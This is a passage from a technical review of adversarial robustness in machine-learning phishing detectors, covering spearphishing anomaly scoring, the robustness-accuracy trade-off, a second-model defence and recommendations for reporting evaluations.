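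Deleting every rule that lowers the score when content appears would make the filter monotonic under additions. The two smaller deletions didn't hurt the filter on ordinary pages, but deleting every negative rule might.

A scoring method for spearphishing, phishing aimed at chosen people, comes closer to a monotonic detector in use. *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) uses records of 372.5 million emails from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They contained fewer than ten known spearphishing attacks, too few to train a classifier. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% would have produced about 370,000 false alarms.

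Their method, directed anomaly scoring, needs no labelled examples. The researchers decide for each feature which direction is more suspicious, for example that few earlier visits to a link's website are worse than many. The score of an email $x$ is then the number of other emails that it matches or exceeds in suspicion on every feature:

$$\text{score}(x) = \#\{\,y : y_j \le x_j \text{ for every feature } j\,\}$$

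with each feature arranged so that higher means more suspicious. Making $x$ more suspicious on one feature can only add emails to this count, so the score is monotonic without any training. An ordinary anomaly detector would also react to values that are unusual in a harmless direction, such as a website that employees have visited exceptionally often.

Combining the features matters because any single warning sign is common. Almost 1.35 million emails, or about 950 a day, paired a known sender name with an address that name had never used before. The full method raised fewer than 10 alerts a day, and one analyst could check a month's worth in under 15 minutes. It detected six of the seven known successful campaigns, nine known attacks that had failed, and two successful attacks that the laboratory hadn't noticed. Standard anomaly detectors with the same features would have needed at least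 nine times as many alerts to find the same number of attacks.

These results show that fixing the direction of each feature's effect on the score can make a phishing detector more accurate when examples are scarce. They don't measure its resistance to evasion, because the attackers in these records weren't trying to beat this score. An attacker who used an employee's hijacked account, or put a fake login page on a website that staff already visit, would look less suspicious on the features the score relies on.

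## What robustness costs in accuracy and false alarms

Making a detector harder to evade often makes it worse on ordinary pages. Classifiers restricted to features that are hard to change made more errors, and the spam detector with five proven guarantees caught fewer spam accounts. Retraining can also reduce accuracy on clean data, although it increased it in several experiments.

There are two main reasons for the loss. First, many features that are easy for phishers to change are still good predictors. Most phishing pages have a high share of outside links because few phishers bother to disguise it, so a detector that ignores this share will miss some phishing pages it could have caught. Second, some legitimate pages look like perturbed phishing pages, as the shop with an outside payment form did in the two-feature example, so a detector can't catch those phishing pages without also flagging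 the legitimate ones.

### A task where the two goals conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built an artificial task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. In a phishing version of the task, suppose that domain age, a feature that is hard for attackers to change, indicates the right class for $p$ = 95% of pages. Each page also has thousands of features that are easy to change and only slightly related to its class. Their values vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of $\eta$ for one class and $-\eta$ for the other.

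With 10,000 easily changed features and $\eta = 0.03$, each feature alone barely helps to predict the class. But their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class more than 99% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on these features. If an attacker shifts each of them by 0.06, a phishing page matches a legitimate page on these features, and the classifier's accuracy falls below 1%.

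Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has an accuracy under attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p$ = 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only domain age is 95% accurate both on clean data and under attack.

The limit comes from legitimate sites with young domains. In this example, 5% of legitimate sites have a young domain and normal low-cost features. After the attack, 95% of phishing pages look the same, so the detector must flag both groups at the same rate. Its detection rate on perturbed pages can therefore be at most 19 times its false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would catch at most 1.9% of perturbed pages. Catching 90% at that false positive rate would require domain age to classify about 99.9% of pages correctly.

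The proof assumes an attacker can make all the easily changed features match those of legitimate pages. Real phishers are more limited because their edits have side effects.

### Setting the balance

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, a different team from the one that studied feature selection for spam filters, divide the error rate under attack into two parts:

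$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

$R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of items the classifier gets wrong without an attack. $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share it gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across its decision boundary.

The training method TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when a perturbation changes the model's output. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, increasing the weight of this penalty from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On handwritten digits, the same increase raised accuracy under attack from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. The loss of clean accuracy therefore depends heavily on the task, and a phishing developer can't use figures from image experiments to predict how large it will be.

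Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which the best classifier under attack assigns every item the same label. It is wrong half the time, but no perturbation can change its output. A phishing detector that flags everything is robust for the same reason, but it is useless because it also flags every legitimate item.

### What later work changed

Later researchers questioned whether accuracy and robustness conflict in real data. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between images of different classes in four datasets. Apart from a few mislabelled or very noisy images, the smallest distance was three to seven times the size of the usual perturbation. They proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart, and attributed the loss of accuracy to current training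 methods.

That argument is weaker for phishing, because an edited phishing page can have the same features as a legitimate one. A developer would have to check how many legitimate pages have features that a phisher could match using the allowed edits.

Training may not find a robust classifier even if one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks that each have a perfectly robust classifier, and proves that any learning method averages less than 51% accuracy under attack across the family.

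Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute much of the loss in clean accuracy to limited data. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they added labelled images. They also tested robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra unlabelled data and a second model trains on all the data with perturbations. With 500,000 unlabelled images, this method raised clean accuracy from 87.3% under adversarial training alone to 91.8%, and accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training had a clean accuracy of 95.2%.

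Robust self-training might suit phishing detection because unlabelled web pages are easy to collect. But the ordinary model that labels those pages would mark any phishing page that already evades it as legitimate, and the robust model trained on those labels would learn the mistake.

Two recent papers also suggest that the loss of accuracy can be smaller than it first appeared. One of them, *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), used much weaker perturbations on training images that the model only barely classified correctly. Clean accuracy improved and robustness hardly changed. Weakening the perturbations on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

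Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved that adversarial training with a sufficiently flexible classifier moves the decision boundary by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the allowed perturbation. If the best possible boundary is smooth, the limit is a constant times $\varepsilon$. These limits are reassuring for small perturbations but not very informative when a phisher adds several hundred links. With limited data, the result also requires a number of examples that grows at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. For 57 features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about $10^{85}$ examples.

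### Why clean accuracy sometimes rises

Perturbed copies are also extra training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had few examples, most clearly on handwritten digits. As they added examples, clean accuracy fell below that of ordinary training. This result may be compatible with the shrinking gap on CIFAR-10. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, for weak attacks, the gap can first grow and then shrink as data increase.

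Whether the copies help depends on what the model learns from them. Raghunathan and colleagues show this with a small linear model, which can be adapted to phishing. Suppose encoded scripts are a sign of phishing and hidden menus are harmless, but the training data contain neither, so the model gives both a weight of 0. The developer then adds a phishing page that has both. If training favors small weights, the model will give each a weight of 0.5, when the right weights are 1 and 0.

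If 5% of ordinary pages have encoded scripts and 40% have hidden menus, the model's average squared error doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, because it now treats hidden menus as a sign of phishing. If the two percentages are swapped, the error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, because the model has learned something about encoded scripts, which are now common. The developer can avoid the increase in error by adding copies with each edit alone, along with legitimate pages that have hidden menus.

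Clean accuracy is also more likely to rise when the perturbations resemble ordinary variation. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network on rotated and shifted photographs, and its clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. Training on misspelt emails may have a similar effect, since genuine emails contain typos too.

### One million pages

Suppose a detector checks 1,000,000 pages, of which 1,000 are phishing, and catches 950 of them. After retraining, it still catches 950, but its false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%.

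| False positive rate | Phishing pages caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% | 99.90% |
| 0.2% | 950 | 1,998 | 32% | 99.80% |

Clean accuracy falls by only a tenth of a point, but two out of three alerts are now wrong instead of about half. The share of alerts that are right is the precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

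where $\pi$ is the share of pages that are phishing, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false positive rate. When $\pi$ is tiny, $F$ has a huge effect. A test set with 1,000 phishing pages and 1,000 legitimate ones would hide the change, because the expected number of false alarms would rise only from one to two.

The retrained detector may still be worth using if it catches enough perturbed pages. If it caught 60 more phishing pages per million, each additional catch would come with about 17 extra false alarms. That might be acceptable if an alert only triggers a second automatic check, but not if it blocks the page. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* argues that when a detector warns users before they submit a form, flagging real banking pages probably loses their trust faster than missing an occasional phishing page.

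### A second model instead of retraining

Gao, Samtani and Shah (2025), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Phishing Website Detectors*, tested the trade-off between robustness and performance on ordinary pages. They object to retraining because it makes one model handle both ordinary and perturbed pages. Changing the model's weights to catch more perturbed pages can make it worse on ordinary ones, and protecting its performance on ordinary pages limits how robust it can become.

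Their alternative leaves the original detector unchanged and adds a second model that checks only the pages the original classifies as legitimate. The second model is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. They trained it only on perturbed phishing pages that had fooled the original detector, so it should reconstruct similar pages well and legitimate pages badly. The autoencoder takes as input a page's tree of HTML elements, including their names, attributes and text.

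If the original detector's score is above its threshold $t = 0.5$, that score stands. Otherwise, the final score is

$$\frac{t}{1 + e/0.005}$$

where $e$ is the reconstruction error. The combined system treats a page as phishing if $e$ is below 0.005, which gives a score above 0.25. A page with an error of 0.002 scores 0.36 and counts as phishing, while one with an error of 0.02 scores 0.1 and passes. The formula ignores how suspicious the original detector found the page, so a page that scored 0.49 gets the same treatment as one that scored 0.01.

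Gao and colleagues collected 10,000 phishing pages from PhishTank, a site where users report phishing, and 10,000 legitimate pages from a ranking of popular sites. They used 80% for training and the rest for testing. They attacked the original detector, a neural network that reads HTML, with the 16 edits from *Raze to the Ground*. Of the 1,920 phishing pages it had caught in the test set, 461 then evaded it. The same attack on the training set produced 1,928 evasive pages, which they used for all the defences.

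They compared the second model with one retrained from scratch on the original data plus the evasive pages, and with the original detector fine-tuned on the evasive pages alone. The table shows the results on unperturbed test pages, with rates computed from the published counts.

| Detector | Clean accuracy | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0% | 96.0% | 20.0% |
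| Retrained | 89.7% | 93.3% | 13.9% |
| Fine-tuned, 2 passes over the data | 87.9% | 96.8% | 21.1% |
| Fine-tuned, 5 passes | 86.8% | 97.3% | 23.8% |
| Fine-tuned, 9 passes | 83.4% | 98.0% | 31.1% |
| Original with second model | 87.6% | 96.1% | 20.8% |

Every defence reduced the number of successful evasions. The second model had the fewest, 147, which lowered the attack success rate from 24% to about 8%. Accuracy on the test set under attack was 84%, compared with 76.5% for the original detector.

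Fine-tuning shows the trade-off most clearly, since each extra pass made the detector more robust but also made it flag more legitimate pages. Every page used for fine-tuning was phishing, so the model could reduce its loss by flagging more pages of every kind. Mixing in legitimate pages might have prevented much of the increase in false alarms.

Retraining didn't lower accuracy on clean pages. Gao and colleagues explain that the retrained detector needed more passes over the data than the original, which improved its performance on those pages. The original may therefore have been undertrained, and a fair comparison would give it the same number of passes. The retrained detector also flagged fewer pages of both kinds. With a lower threshold, it could have caught more phishing, possibly including more of the perturbed pages, at the same false positive rate as the others. We can't tell from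 the experiment whether the second model would still perform better in that comparison.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the second model preserves performance on clean data. That model can only add alerts, and on the unperturbed test pages it added 17, one for a phishing page and 16 for legitimate pages. This raised the false positive rate by 0.8 percentage points. Among a million pages with 1,000 phishing pages, that would mean about 8,000 extra false alarms, eight times as many as the detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would raise. The original detector's 20% false positive rate is already far too high for a browser, so it's unclear how the method would affect a usable detector.

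The second model, an autoencoder, also flags only pages that resemble the attacks in its training data. If a phisher fools the original detector with a new kind of edit, the autoencoder may reconstruct the page badly and so classify it as legitimate.

*Shapes are not enough* (2026) reports that, in an experiment outside phishing, a separate network trained to recognise perturbed inputs reduced the rate of successful attacks to about 5% to 8%, lower than adversarial training did. The network wrongly removed a negligible amount of clean data, but every input required an extra model call. The paper also notes that adversarial training can reduce performance on clean data when the model already has enough examples.

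### Why published gains can't be ranked

Researchers test robustness with different attacks, and the choice of attack can matter more than the choice of defence. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, the DeepWordBug attack made one logistic regression model miss 97% of the phishing emails it had previously caught, while the Pruthi attack made it miss only 6%. Zhang and colleagues' network was 56.6% accurate under one common image attack and 81.6% accurate under another.

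Attacks with the same numerical budget can differ. With a budget of 10% of the characters, Chiper and Ionescu search for damaging edits, while Sajad changes characters at random. Attack success rates also depend on which items the researchers attack, as in the earlier example with 1,000 phishing pages.

A fixed threshold such as 0.5 also causes trouble, because retraining can shift all of a model's scores and make it flag more pages. Balanced test sets hide how much the extra false alarms lower precision. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on models that use tabular features, includes the URL data that Simonetto and colleagues used, half of which is phishing. A detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 2% would have a precision of 98% on such a set, but less than 5% if one page in 1,000 were phishing.

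Some results, such as those for spelling correction, also come from attacks that didn't take the defence into account. Zhang and colleagues list several image defences that retained at most 15% accuracy against attacks that other researchers designed to overcome them. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, and recommend testing attacks on defended and undefended models and adapting each attack to the defence.

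### What a comparable report would contain

Readers could compare two defences much more easily if each study reported:

- **Detection rates at the same false positive rate.** The researchers should reset the threshold for each model on separate data, for example to a rate of 0.1%, and report detection on clean and perturbed phishing before and after the defence.
- **Results on enough legitimate items.** With 2,000 legitimate pages, a rate of 0.1% means only two expected false alarms. Even zero false alarms in 3,000 pages would only just show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. The set should include legitimate items with the same properties as the perturbed phishing, such as typos or hidden menus.
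- **Precision at a realistic share of phishing.** Ahmed and Pourmoafi likewise recommend making the practical effect of false positives a standard part of testing.
- **The exact attack.** This includes the allowed edits, the attacker's knowledge, the number of queries, and whether the researchers edited real items or only feature values. Results at several budgets would show how quickly the defence fails.
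- **A new attack on the complete defended system.** The attacker should face the cleaning step, every model and the final threshold together. At least one kind of perturbation should be absent from the training data.
- **A fair undefended baseline.** It should train for as long as the defended model and, where possible, on as many items. Several training runs would show how much the results vary by chance.
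- **Later test data.** The test items should be newer than the training items, and variants of one page or message should never appear in both sets.
- **Raw counts.** Gao and colleagues published theirs, which makes it possible to calculate the false positive rates that their summary measures leave out.
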